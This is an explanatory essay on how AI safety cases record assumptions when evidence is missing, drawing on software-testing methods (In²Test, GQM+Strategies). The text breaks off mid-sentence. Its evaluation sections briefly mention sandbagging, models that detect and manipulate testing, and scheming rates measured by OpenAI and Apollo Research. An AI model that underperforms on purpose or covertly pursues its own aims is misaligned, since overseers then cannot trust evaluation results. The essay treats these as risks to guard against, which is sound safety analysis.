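# Recording and checking assumptions in AI safety cases when evidence is missing

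## Safety cases, evaluations and the assumptions that join them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, somebody independent reviews it, and a regulator or a board uses it to decide whether to approve the system. Nuclear power stations, oil platforms and military aircraft have had safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, researchers and some AI developers have been trying to write them for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

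No safety case proves every step of its argument. The unproven steps rest on assumptions, which are statements that the writers believe but have not shown to be true in the setting at hand. In AI safety cases, many assumptions link what a model did in a test to what it could do in the world.

### Where safety cases come from

Older safety law often prescribed specific precautions. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a history by an Australian offshore-safety official, quotes British regulations from 1965 that barred anyone from using a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. Such a rule suits a common machine much better than a one-off chemical plant, whose operators know it better than any regulator can. A safety case therefore requires the operator to work out what could go wrong, put controls in place and convince a regulator who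 can stop the work.

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to need safety cases. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires every nuclear plant to hold a licence, and a standard condition of that licence is an adequate safety case. Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and an accident at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive. Britain put the directive into effect in 1984 by requiring written safety reports from manufacturers with major hazards on site. Offshore oil platforms did not need safety cases until after 167 men died on Piper Alpha in 1988.

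The record since then is mixed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan with 14 service personnel, even though the aircraft had a safety case. ONR's *Safety cases*, the June 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, lists the failings that the official review found. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that its original safety case existed. The review also criticised safety cases written to argue that an aircraft was safe without asking what might make it unsafe. AI developers are borrowing a practice that most practitioners think works but for which there is little empirical evidence, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) concede in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

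AI developers have only partly adopted safety cases. As of late 2026, neither of two leading developers requires one for every model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case only when a model reaches a "critical capability level", a threshold at which it could pose severe risk without safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's public models and some internal ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies, but these policies each cover a whole company, whereas a safety case must be about one system.

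### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is an assertion that the writers of the case set out to show is true. ONR's example is the claim that nuclear fuel will stay intact and contain its radioactive products, both in normal operation and during any fault the operator has foreseen. Evidence consists of the facts offered to support the claim, such as test results, engineering calculations or operating experience. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

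It is easy to leave out the argument because good evidence seems sufficient on its own. Suppose samples of fuel cladding survived a certain temperature in a test rig. To conclude that the cladding in a reactor will survive any anticipated fault, someone still has to argue that the samples resemble it and that no such fault will push the temperature higher. Either step might rest on an assumption, and ONR expects a safety case to identify its key assumptions, the basis for each, and how sensitive the conclusion is to them.

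The same omission has turned up in AI. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One of its claims concerns novel attacks, which resemble nothing seen before. Three pieces of evidence support this claim: the developer monitors for such attacks, will revise the safety case if one appears, and has an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety researchers at the University of York, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template puts evidence where an argument should be. They have a point, because the evidence doesn't explain why monitoring would catch a new kind of attack before it did its damage. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that the harm could come faster than anyone could respond. A full argument would have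 had to include the assumption that there will be time to respond.

A safety case also needs an objective, which defines "safe enough", and a scope, which defines where the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch a numerical objective, under which the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of the system causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. Goemans and colleagues decline to set a number because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably tie test results to one. Their choice seems more honest, but it leaves much to the reader's judgement.

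### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators cannot test dangerous abilities directly, for example by asking a model to attack a power grid, so they use proxy tasks that are safe to run and stand in for the dangerous task.

The cyber template, for example, starts from a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In its main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and recover a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark these exercises by checking whether the solver has recovered the string.

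To interpret a score, the evaluators need to know how well a non-expert and a somewhat more skilled "cybersecurity apprentice" would do on the same exercises with only an internet search. The claim fails if the model raises the non-expert to the apprentice's level or above. The best way to get these baselines is to have people attempt the exercises, though study volunteers do not have the motives or practical constraints of real attackers.

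The score also depends on elicitation, the effort that evaluators make to get a model to show its full ability. They can try better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, add software that lets it work through many steps on its own, or train it further on examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues recommend continuing until further effort brings little improvement. Low scores can still mislead, either because the evaluators did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. That judgement is now dated, and Anthropic declines to give guarantees about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Google also worries that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's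 abilities than the company puts into assessing them.

A safety case makes an inability argument when its main claim is that the model lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. The claim is meant to hold even without safeguards. A developer can also argue from control (the safeguards would stop the model) or from trustworthiness (the model could do harm but will not). Inability is the simplest of these arguments, but it is the one that weakens as AI advances. Anthropic expects a case about sabotage by misaligned models to rely heavily on the models' limitations at first, and to need monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the models' inclinations as the risk gets harder to rule out.

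### From a failed test to a decision to deploy

Stripped down, an inability argument is a chain with three links:

1. The model failed these tasks.
2. Therefore it lacks the capability.
3. Therefore it is safe to deploy here.

Only "the model failed these tasks" is an observation. It still needs some checking, because the marking software might be faulty or someone might misread the results, but an independent reviewer can settle this by reading the transcripts.

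The claim that a model lacks a capability is an inference. In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues replace a claim about vulnerability discovery in general with one about a particular set of exercises, and they say this works only if the exercises and test conditions represent the real world. To check this, experts can judge how closely the exercises resemble an actual attack, and researchers can test whether a model's results under old conditions predict its results under new ones. But Goemans and colleagues leave another claim "as an assumption unsupported by evidence", namely that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model. They also assume, without evidence, that choosing tasks and thresholds well is enough to make the proxy tasks adequate.

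They use almost the same label for the claim that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, which is true by definition because "novel" just means "not conventional". A reader who relies on the label alone would treat this claim like the other two, which could turn out to be false.

The claim "It is safe to deploy here" also depends on assumptions about the world outside the test. The developer has to have thought of the risk models that matter. Under the template, developers test at least the easiest kinds of attack, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is plausible but would fail for a model that is weak at beginners' exercises and strong at some specialised step. The setting also has to stay roughly as described. To allow for change, Buhl and colleagues include in their sketch a margin for a year of expected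 improvement in prompting and supporting software, after which the developer must prepare a new case.

Under Google's framework, if the assessment finds that a model has reached none of the thresholds, the company deems the model's risk acceptable "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. The word "should" covers all the assumptions that connect the assessment to that conclusion. The framework also provides for early-warning tests, a safety buffer and monitoring after release. A buffer reduces the harm from a wrong assumption but does not show that the assumption was wrong.

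This matters more for AI than for an aircraft, if Feakins and colleagues are right. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. They criticise AI safety cases for arguing mostly from what developers find just before release. When an argument rests almost entirely on tests, little else supports its conclusion if the tests mislead. This applies even to inability arguments, although one could reply that nobody has to design in the absence of an ability.

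### Four things that are easy to confuse

In an invented example, a model with access to a web browser solves three of forty capture-the-flag exercises, and its developer concludes that the model could not help a non-expert break into a real power company.

The score is evidence. The argument also assumes that a model with such a score could give no useful help in a real attack, which nothing has established for this model in this setting. The browser is a context factor, a feature of the setting that can make the assumption true or false. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier systems' capabilities depend on prompting, the tools connected to them and the other systems they work with. The assumption might hold for a model in a chat window but fail once a customer connects it to specialised hacking software.

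Writers on safety cases do not always separate features of the setting from beliefs that may be false. Buhl and colleagues use the heading "assumptions" for the conditions under which a case holds, and list under it both the period the case covers, which anyone can look up, and beliefs about how well the safeguards work.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has done what it reasonably can to reduce it. In established safety practice, someone must be responsible for that risk. Feakins and colleagues describe a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on each Risk Report, which must analyse the risk left after safeguards.

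Mixing up an assumption with an accepted risk is probably the most harmful of these confusions. "We accept the risk that our tests missed something" sounds like a risk owner's decision, but if nobody has estimated how likely the miss is or how bad it would be, it is unclear what they have accepted. Actual estimates also rest on assumptions. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. That could be reasonable, but the developer would still be assuming that a rate measured in tests holds in use.

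### A practice from software engineering

Software quality engineers have dealt with a smaller version of this problem. They had to plan testing without data on how code inspection and testing relate to each other. In an approach called In²Test, they wrote down the supposed relationship and its context, turned it into a rule that could fail, and tracked how often it held.

The same practice might bring rigor to the steps from a model failing a test to the model lacking a capability, and from there to its being safe to deploy, because people also rely on these relationships before anyone has established them. The main worry is that feedback is harder to get safely. A software team can test its code to find out whether the rule pointed to the right parts, but a developer who assumes that a model cannot help someone attack a power company has no safe way to test that assumption, and may learn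 that it is wrong only from an attack.

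## How software engineers write down an unproved relationship

Software teams look for defects mainly by having inspectors read the code and testers run it. Teams typically do one after the other, and the testers don't use what the inspectors found. With In²Test, short for "integrated inspection and testing", the team inspects first and then concentrates its testing where the inspection results suggest that defects remain.

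*Integrating Inspection and Test Processes based on Context-Specific Assumptions* (Elberzhager, Münch and colleagues, 2012) divides the work into five steps. First, the inspectors record how many defects they found in each part of the code, or how many of each type. Second, someone checks that the inspection was good enough to rely on, for example by comparing the inspectors' reading speed with that of earlier inspections. Third, the team chooses which parts of the code or types of defect to concentrate on. Fourth, the testers select or write test cases to match, and fifth, they run them. If the chosen parts have more defects, the testers carry on. If not, the team revises its assumptions and redirects the testing. Testers can also test some of the parts they had meant to skip, which gives better evidence that skipping them was right.

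### The missing relationship

To choose what to test, the team needs to know how the defects that inspectors find relate to the defects that testers will find later. Suppose inspectors find 45 defects in one module and 4 in another, and the programmers fix them all. The first module might be badly written and contain many more defects, so testers should start there. Or its inspection may have been thorough. If the first module began with 50 defects and the second with 10, the first now has 5 left and the second has 6. The team cannot tell which case it is in from the inspection counts alone.

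Research hasn't settled the matter. Elberzhager and colleagues cite reviews that found no clear theory of software inspections and no universal theory of testing. Reported defect detection rates for inspections and testing range from 10% to 90%. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether inspectors and testers catch the same types of defect. Even the size of a class (a self-contained unit of code) is a poor predictor of defects, since some studies found small classes more prone to them and others found the opposite.

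Later evidence is also discouraging. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed data from Qt, a large software project written mainly in C++, and added data from Google's Chrome browser. They tested whether features of code review, a lighter modern form of inspection, explain how many defects people report after release. The apparent influence of these features changed from release to release and depended heavily on which variables were in the model. Models without review measures fitted as well or better. The study bears only indirectly on In²Test, because it mostly measured how the reviews went, such as the number of reviewers and the length of the discussion, and it counted defects after release. Still, it gives little reason to expect a single relationship that every team could look up.

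### What goes into the record

A team without evidence about the relationship writes down an assumption about it. Many of the practitioners who took part in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) said that people forget assumptions that nobody articulates at the time. Pieced together from the examples in the In²Test articles, a new record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
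|---|---|
| Assumption | Parts of the code where inspectors find many defects will yield more defects in testing |
| Derivation | Empirical: studies elsewhere found that defects cluster in a few modules |
| Context factors | The inspectors have little experience |
| Selection rule | Test the classes with a high inspection defect count |
| Threshold | More than 11 defects, because the worst class had 14 |
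| Significance count | 0, because the rule is new |
| Scope of validity | This context only, with no successes so far |

A team can derive an assumption analytically, by reasoning about its own process, or empirically, by borrowing a finding from other projects or noticing a pattern in its own. For example, it might reason that if the inspectors ran out of time and skipped half the system, the skipped half probably holds more of the remaining defects.

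The assumption in the table is borrowed from research on other projects. Illes-Seifert and Paech (2009), in *The vital few and trivial many*, found that a small number of files accounted for most of the defects in nine open-source projects, even across several releases. But the assumption is about the defects that remain after inspectors have removed some, which that finding does not cover. The two modules above, with 50 defects and 10, fit the clustering pattern but still break the assumption. A finding from other projects is a good reason to write an assumption down, but the team has to check it on its own project.

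An assumption may hold only in some contexts, so a change in context can reverse the advice based on it. In one example from Elberzhager and colleagues, the assumption holds only when the inspectors have little experience, because experienced inspectors find most of the problems and leave little for the testers. A manager who doesn't know this may keep the same testing plan when experienced inspectors become available, and spend the testing budget on code with few problems left. *An Exploratory Study on Automatic Identification of Assumptions* (2024), which covers the frameworks that programmers use to build neural networks, also notes that an assumption can be valid in one project and invalid in another.

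In²Test handles context more loosely than the inspector example suggests. In *Focusing Testing by Using Inspection and Product Metrics*, Elberzhager, Kremer and colleagues (2013) say that it considers context factors "only informally". In the 2012 article, Elberzhager and colleagues suggest that only a few factors matter much and that experienced practitioners usually know which. That may well be true of a team that has inspected code for years, but it is less reassuring in a field where nobody has that experience.

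### Turning an assumption into a rule

"Many defects" is too vague to act on, and anyone could defend it later by changing what "many" means. A selection rule prevents this by pairing an action with a condition that is either true or false. For example, engineers might run unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, if inspectors found more than 11 defects in the class.

The number 11 comes from a rule that sets the threshold at 80% of the highest defect count in any inspected class. The highest count was 14, which gives 11.2. Elberzhager and colleagues round this down to 11, so testers concentrate on classes with 12 or more defects. This makes "high" relative to the worst class in the batch. Testers would still focus on the worst class if it had only 2 defects, and they would pass over a class with 70 if the worst had 100.

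The 80% figure is arbitrary. Elberzhager and colleagues also use 50% in one example, and they expect each team to set thresholds for its own context. For four classes with 40, 39, 14 and 7 inspection defects, they set the threshold at 32 in one article and 25 in another. Both thresholds select the same two classes in this example.

One assumption can produce many rules. For the assumption in the table, Elberzhager and colleagues suggest five conditions for testing a part of the system:

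- The inspectors found more than 20 defects in it.
- They found more than 8 major defects.
- They found more than 15 defects per 1,000 lines of code.
- They found more than 12 defects, and the part has more than 600 lines.
- They found more than 12 defects, and the part had more than 20 defects in the past two releases.

Testers can end up testing different code depending on which rule they use. Of the four classes just mentioned, those with 40 and 39 defects exceed a threshold of 25 defects. Those with 39, 14 and 7 defects exceed a threshold of 0.05 defects per line, but the class with 40 does not, because it is 1,364 lines long. Only the class with 39 defects is selected by both rules, although they express the same assumption.

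When a rule fails, the team should therefore suspect the rule before it gives up the assumption. The danger is that the team can always write another rule, so it never has to give up the assumption.

The record also includes a count of how often the assumption has held. *Guiding Testing Activities by Predicting Defect-prone Parts Using Product and Inspection Metrics* (Elberzhager, Kremer and colleagues, 2012) gives an assumption a significance of 1 after its first success and adds a point each time it holds in a later run. This number is unrelated to statistical significance and leaves out failures, so a count of 2 could mean two successes in two runs or two in ten.

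The scope of validity consists of the context, which is where the assumption applies, and the count, which is how often it has held there. If the count comes from inexperienced inspectors, it is not evidence that the assumption holds for experienced ones.

### Keeping assumptions that conflict

Elberzhager, Eschbach and Münch (2011), in *The Relevance of Assumptions and Context Factors*, offer five assumptions as a starting point for other teams. The letter A marks the ones they derived analytically and E the ones they derived empirically:

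- A1: If a team had no defined criterion for choosing what to inspect, many defects remain in the parts that nobody inspected, so testing should concentrate on those parts.
- A2: Inspection and testing differ in how well they find various types of defect, so each should concentrate on the types it finds most easily.
- E1: Parts where inspectors find many defects will yield more defects in testing.
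- E2: Parts where inspectors find many defects, and which are also small, will yield more defects in testing.
- E3: The types of defect that inspectors find most often are types that testers will find more of.

Testers would have to divide their time between A1 and E1, since following A1 means testing code that nobody has inspected and following E1 means testing code in which inspectors have found defects. A1 and E1 could both still be true. A2 and E3 are harder to reconcile. Suppose most of the defects that inspectors find are wrong calculations. Testers following E3 would look for more wrong calculations. Testers following A2 would leave those to the inspectors, who evidently find them easily, and look for problems like slow performance, which is easiest to detect when the system is running.

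For a few types of defect, it is fairly clear whether inspection or testing works better. For example, only inspection can find a misleading comment in the code. For many other types, nobody knows which works better. Elberzhager and colleagues acknowledge that A2 and E3 seem to contradict each other, but they keep both and leave future evaluations to show which is true in which context.

Keeping two contradictory rules doesn't help a team plan its testing. In²Test addresses this with a calibration, which a team carries out before relying on the method in a new setting. The team inspects the code, and the testers then test it as usual, without using the inspection results. Afterwards, the team compares the classes each rule would have selected with the classes where testers found defects. If the team has kept old records, it can use those instead. Either way, it can judge contradictory rules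 on the same data without leaving code untested because of a bad guess.

The 2012 studies went further by including opposite assumptions. Elberzhager and colleagues wrote down the assumption that many inspection defects mean more defects in testing, and also the assumption that few inspection defects mean more defects in testing. Recording both allows the more natural-sounding assumption to be compared with its opposite.

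### From observation to theory

The 2011 article adapts its grades of evidence from Albert Endres and Dieter Rombach's 2003 handbook of software engineering. In the handbook, a conjecture is a guess or a belief. A hypothesis is a statement that people accept tentatively, perhaps only in one context. A law is a relationship that stays constant under certain conditions, as far as anyone knows. To count as a law, a statement needs a validated hypothesis, a clear account of what kinds of study validated it, and repetitions of those studies in different environments. A theory explains why the law holds.

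Elberzhager and colleagues use fewer stages. Someone makes an observation and states an assumption about it. If tests support the assumption, it becomes an evaluated assumption, and someone may eventually find a theory that explains it. The team can also start from a theory, derive assumptions from it and test those.

The word "assumption" covers both conjectures and hypotheses, which can be hard to tell apart. "Evaluated assumption" replaces "law" but means something much weaker, because the team accepts it only in the context where they gathered the evidence. In that respect it is closer to the handbook's hypothesis. In a new context, the team has to start again from the assumption.

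This modesty looks wise, because the evidence for some of the handbook's laws is weak. Shape of Code's review of the handbook, *An evidence-based software engineering book from 2002* (2023), counts 50 laws, 25 hypotheses and 12 conjectures, and complains that the evidence often consists of short experiments with a handful of people or a few hundred lines of code. In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2020) checked five of the handbook's claims against records from 1,356 developers who each completed the same ten programming tasks. They found support for only one, that quality leads to productivity, which the handbook calls a hypothesis. The four unsupported claims were three laws and one hypothesis.

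The tasks were training exercises that usually took an afternoon, so the result does not refute the laws for large projects, but it does show that calling a relationship a "law" is little guarantee that it holds.

Elberzhager and colleagues quote Jeffery and Scott, who partly blame a lack of theory for the confusion in research on inspections. Elberzhager and colleagues reply that it is often more promising to gather evidence in one context first and look for a theory later. That gets a team started, but a team that doesn't know why an assumption holds can only guess which changes in context would break it.

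### Tying assumptions to goals

An In²Test record shows what a team assumes and how often the assumption has been right, but not what else would fail if it were false. GQM+Strategies, a related method by some of the same researchers, does show this. It builds on Goal Question Metric (GQM), a way of planning measurements in which a team states a goal, asks questions that would show whether it has met the goal, and collects only the data needed to answer them. GQM+Strategies adds the strategy for reaching each goal, the lower-level goals that follow from the strategy, and the context factors and assumptions behind each choice.

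*Linking Software Development and Business Strategy Through Measurement* (Basili, Heidrich and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the method with an example company, ABC. ABC sells customers access to information over the web, so its revenue depends on how often they use the service. The company wants to raise profit by 10% a year, starting in two years. It could charge more or cut development costs, but it decides to add functionality at regular intervals. It therefore has to assume that added functionality will make customers more satisfied and that satisfied customers will use the service more.

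The strategy gives the software department the goal of releasing a version every six months with at least 5% more functionality than the last, drawn from customers' requests, at a cost within 10% of the estimate. To do this, the department adopts MoSCoW, a method for rating the importance of requirements, and COCOMO, a model for estimating costs. It notes as a context factor that an expert can advise on MoSCoW but ABC has never used the method. It assumes that it can measure functionality, perhaps by counting lines of code, and that customers will keep making requests. One level down, a development group has the goal of applying the two methods well and assumes that training a few people will be enough.

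Two releases a year, each adding 5% more functionality, compound to 10.25% annual growth (1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025), which is close to the profit target. Basili and colleagues don't explain why profit should grow about as fast as functionality. If ABC's managers believed it would, this was another assumption, and they should have written it down.

ABC decides in advance how it will read the results. Basili and colleagues call this an interpretation model and write it as a chain of "if" and "else" conditions, which come to four cases:

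| Profit grew by at least 10% | Functionality grew as planned | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | ABC has met its goal |
| Yes | No | The assumptions are wrong; perhaps one particular feature caused the gain |
| No | No | The software department's strategy did not work |
| No | Yes | Some assumption is wrong, or ABC chose the wrong strategy for raising profit |

The second case is the most impressive part of the model because it prompts a search for a mistake when profit rises without the thing that was supposed to raise it. Most companies with rising profits would not look for one. In the first case, ABC met its goal, which supports the assumption about customers but doesn't prove it, because a competitor might have gone out of business that year.

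The model links each assumption to particular goals and strategies, so ABC can also see what to reconsider when an assumption proves false. For example, if training a few people turns out not to be enough, the company can find the plans that assumed it would be. The links are useful only if they stay current, and *Experiences and Insights from Applying GQM+Strategies in a Systems Product Development Organisation* (2013) advises updating the model whenever someone revisits an assumption or a context factor.

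There was little evidence for the method at first. In *GQM+Strategies*, an early short paper, Basili, Heidrich and colleagues write that they had applied it retrospectively to several projects but had not yet used it from start to finish to build a measurement programme.

### Which assumption was false?

The fourth case in the table shows the method's main weakness. ABC delivered the functionality and profit still fell short, so something the company believed is false, but the interpretation model doesn't identify what. Customers may not have cared for the new features, or they may have liked them but had no reason to use the service more often. They may have used it more while rising costs offset the extra revenue. Or the department may have measured functionality in lines of code and delivered 5% more code that was useless.

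ABC chose to add functionality because it assumed that customers would respond. If they don't, the strategy is wrong because the assumption is false, so "some assumption is wrong" is not really an alternative to "ABC chose the wrong strategy" either.

If several hypotheses together predict a result and the result doesn't occur, this shows only that at least one of them is false. Philosophers call this general difficulty holist underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that it arises because nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation from all the others.

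Astronomers faced the problem in the 1840s, when Uranus was not following the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory. Either the theory was wrong or one of their other assumptions was. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier suspected the assumption about the number of planets, though they had not identified it by logic alone, and the discovery of Neptune in 1846 proved them right.

A company can narrow the search by measuring more of the steps in between. Basili and colleagues expect results from the software department to help show whether a shortfall in profit came from higher costs, too little functionality or late releases. Those results cover only ABC's side of the chain. ABC could also measure the customers' side by counting visits, which should be easy because it earns its money from use of the service. If visits rose and profit did not, the assumption about customers still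 stands and costs are the more likely cause. If visits stayed flat, a survey could show whether customers were no happier than before, or happier but no more inclined to visit.

In²Test has the same problem on a smaller scale. When an assumption fails its evaluation, Elberzhager and colleagues consider three explanations: the assumption is wrong in general, the team overlooked or misjudged a context factor, or the assumption needs slight changes and more evaluations to reach the level of significance the team wanted. A badly chosen threshold is a fourth possibility.

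A software team can at least investigate with little effort, by changing the threshold or replacing the number of defects with defects per line, then applying the new rule to the data it already has. If the new rule selects the right classes, the old rule was probably at fault and the assumption may be sound. But almost any assumption will fit old data after enough adjustments, so the team should trust the new rule only if it also works on the next batch of code.

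## How recorded assumptions are scored and revised, and what the studies found

A team can find out whether a rule works on the next batch of code only if it knows which parts still had defects after inspection. Testers who follow the rule learn only about the parts it selects. If they find defects there, the rule looks good, even if the parts they skipped had more.

### Calibration

The calibration described earlier avoids this problem because the testers cover all the code before the team checks which classes each rule would have picked. In the 2013 article, Elberzhager and colleagues add that the team should store the data, context and results to reuse in later runs.

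An inspection can help predict something only if it is done well enough, and a new team may have little to judge that by. Elberzhager, Rosbach and colleagues (2012), in *Inspection and Test Process Integration based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies*, studied a Java tool called DETECT that nobody had inspected systematically before. They compared its inspection with two from their earlier study of a similar tool. The DETECT inspectors read about 630 lines an hour, against 550 and 685 in the earlier inspections. This was faster than the literature recommends, but they accepted the speed, partly because the checklists directed each inspector to particular parts of the code.

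Once testers have covered everything, the team can score any number of rules with almost no extra work, including rules nobody thought of until the results came in. Some will fit by luck, so the results are easy to overrate.

### Scoring a rule

In²Test counts a rule as effective if it selects every class in which testers found defects, and ineffective if it misses any. Elberzhager and colleagues split these two verdicts into four quality categories. In the table, a class is "defective" if testers found defects in it and "clean" if they found none, though a clean class may still have defects.

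| Category | What the rule selects | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the defective classes and no clean ones | Effective |
| 2 | All the defective classes and some of the clean ones | Effective |
| 3 | Some of the defective classes but not all | Ineffective |
| 4 | None of the defective classes | Ineffective |

A rule that selects every class doesn't count, because it would save no testing.

A rule is effective only if it picks every defective class, even if it also picks classes without defects. A rule that picks nine of ten defective classes is therefore ineffective, while one that picks three of four classes to catch a single defective one is effective. This standard suits a team that intends to leave the classes a rule doesn't pick untested. In their article on context-specific assumptions, Elberzhager and colleagues also allow a rule to pass if it misses no more than an agreed amount.

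Precision and recall give a finer score. Precision is the share of the selected classes that are defective, and recall is the share of the defective classes that the rule selected. The F-measure combines the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1, and a low value for either precision or recall pulls it down.

Elberzhager and colleagues work through an example with four classes from JSeq, a small Java tool. The inspection counts and lengths of these classes appeared earlier, and the example adds their test results.

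| Class | Inspection defects | Of which crash defects | Lines of code | Inspection defects per line | Mean method length (lines) | Test defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 231 | 0.06 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 1,364 | 0.03 | 13.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 39 | 0 | 701 | 0.06 | 8.1 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 115 | 0.06 | 7.0 | 0 |

The rule "test the classes with more than 25 inspection defects" selects classes 2 and 3. One of these two is defective, so precision is 0.5. Class 3 is the only defective class and the rule selects it, so recall is 1. The F-measure is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. The other rules score as follows:

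| Test the classes with | Selected | Category | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 25 inspection defects | 2, 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| More than 0.05 inspection defects per line | 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| More than 0.05 inspection defects per line, and over 500 lines | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one crash defect, and a mean method length under 10 lines (rule A3.01) | 1, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

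As a baseline, testing all four classes would give a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F-measure of 0.4. The density rule's F-measure of 0.5 is only slightly better than having no rule.

The perfect score is also sensitive to the threshold. Class 3 had 39 inspection defects in 701 lines, or 0.056 per line. With a threshold of 0.06 instead of 0.05, the combined rule would have selected nothing, and the density rule alone would have selected only classes 1 and 4, which were clean.

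The rule "more than 25" assumes that classes with many inspection defects will also have more defects in testing. Class 2 had the most inspection defects, yet testers found no defects in it. The rule still passes because class 3 had only one fewer inspection defect and so also exceeded the threshold.

The F-measure gives precision and recall equal weight, so it can give the more dangerous rule a higher score. Suppose four classes in a large batch are defective. A rule that selects three of them and nothing else scores 0.86. A rule that selects all four along with four clean ones scores 0.67, even though it misses none. A team that mainly wants to avoid missing defects should look at recall first.

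A worse problem with the significance count in the record is that it leaves out failures. Elberzhager, Münch and Assmann (2014), in *Analyzing the relationships between inspections and testing*, compared a "confidence counter" with the quality categories and the F-measure. They concluded that the F-measure suits industry better than the counter and gives more detail about whether a relationship is valid.

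### Revising the record after a run

After each run, the team decides whether the assumption held, failed, or was not fairly tested because the context was different. In the model Elberzhager and colleagues propose, each outcome changes the record differently.

Suppose a team assumes that testers will find more defects where inspectors found many. This has held in three runs with inexperienced inspectors, so the count is 3, and the team plans a fourth run on the same basis.

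- **The assumption held.** The rule selected every defective class, so the count rises to 4.
- **The assumption failed.** The inspectors were inexperienced, as planned, but the rule missed defects. The team replaces the rule and the assumption with alternatives, and the new count starts at 1.
- **The context was different.** The inspectors turned out to be experienced and had already found most of the defects, wherever they were. The team keeps the old record, still at 3, for inexperienced inspectors. For experienced ones it adopts another assumption, for example that testers can skip the inspected parts. This starts at 1, or gains a point if it has already succeeded in that context.

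Keeping the old record when the context was different is sensible, because the assumption may still hold the next time the inspectors are inexperienced.

This outcome can also be used as an excuse. Hardly any two projects are identical, so after a failure somebody can nearly always find a difference to blame, and an assumption protected in this way would never fail. Teams can guard against this by writing down before the run which differences would matter. In²Test has the team record the context before applying the rules, but it handles context informally, which leaves plenty of room for argument afterwards.

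Starting a replacement assumption at 1 seems too generous. The team chooses it because it fits the latest results, so it hasn't yet predicted anything. Yet it has the same count as an assumption the team wrote down in advance and then confirmed. Starting it at 0 would distinguish the two.

The procedure in the 2013 article also penalizes failure less. In one example, a rule that was effective in two of four runs keeps a count of 2. Elberzhager and colleagues suggest investigating why the rule got worse, perhaps because some influence on the project changed. This approach is reasonable for a rule with a good history, but a team that mixes the two procedures could end up with counts that mean different things.

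### The JSeq study

JSeq had about 8,500 lines of code in 76 classes, mostly written by one developer. In each of two runs, four inspectors read four critical classes and one developer tested them. The two runs used different classes.

Elberzhager and colleagues later used the data to compare 14 assumptions and 118 selection rules. Two assumptions concerned only inspection defects, four concerned only the code, and eight combined the two. The code measures were class length, mean method length and McCabe complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. The rules also differed in whether they used the number of inspection defects or the number per line, and in which defect severities they included.

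Of the 118 rules, 19 were effective in the first run and 35 in the second. Only 11 were effective in both, and 75 were effective in neither. Elberzhager and colleagues conclude that inspection defects are a suitable predictor in this context and that combining them with certain code measures works best.

The rise from 19 to 35 probably has nothing to do with the quality of the rules, because testers found defects in only one class in the second run. If each threshold divides the classes into "large" and "small" with none left over, the defective class must fall on one side, so either "test the large classes" or "test the small classes" must select it. A rule that combines two measures has four versions, such as "large class and many defects", and one of them must select the defective class.

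The 118 rules consist of 11 such pairs and 24 such groups of four. When one class is defective, this guarantees 11 + 24 = 35 effective rules, wherever the defects are, which is the number Elberzhager and colleagues found.

The 11 rules that worked in both runs look more impressive. If the successes in each run had fallen on the 118 rules at random, the expected number of rules effective in both would be:

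19 × 35 ÷ 118 ≈ 5.6

The actual number is about twice that. But the calculation treats the rules as if they succeed or fail separately, and they don't. Five of the 11 are simple rules:

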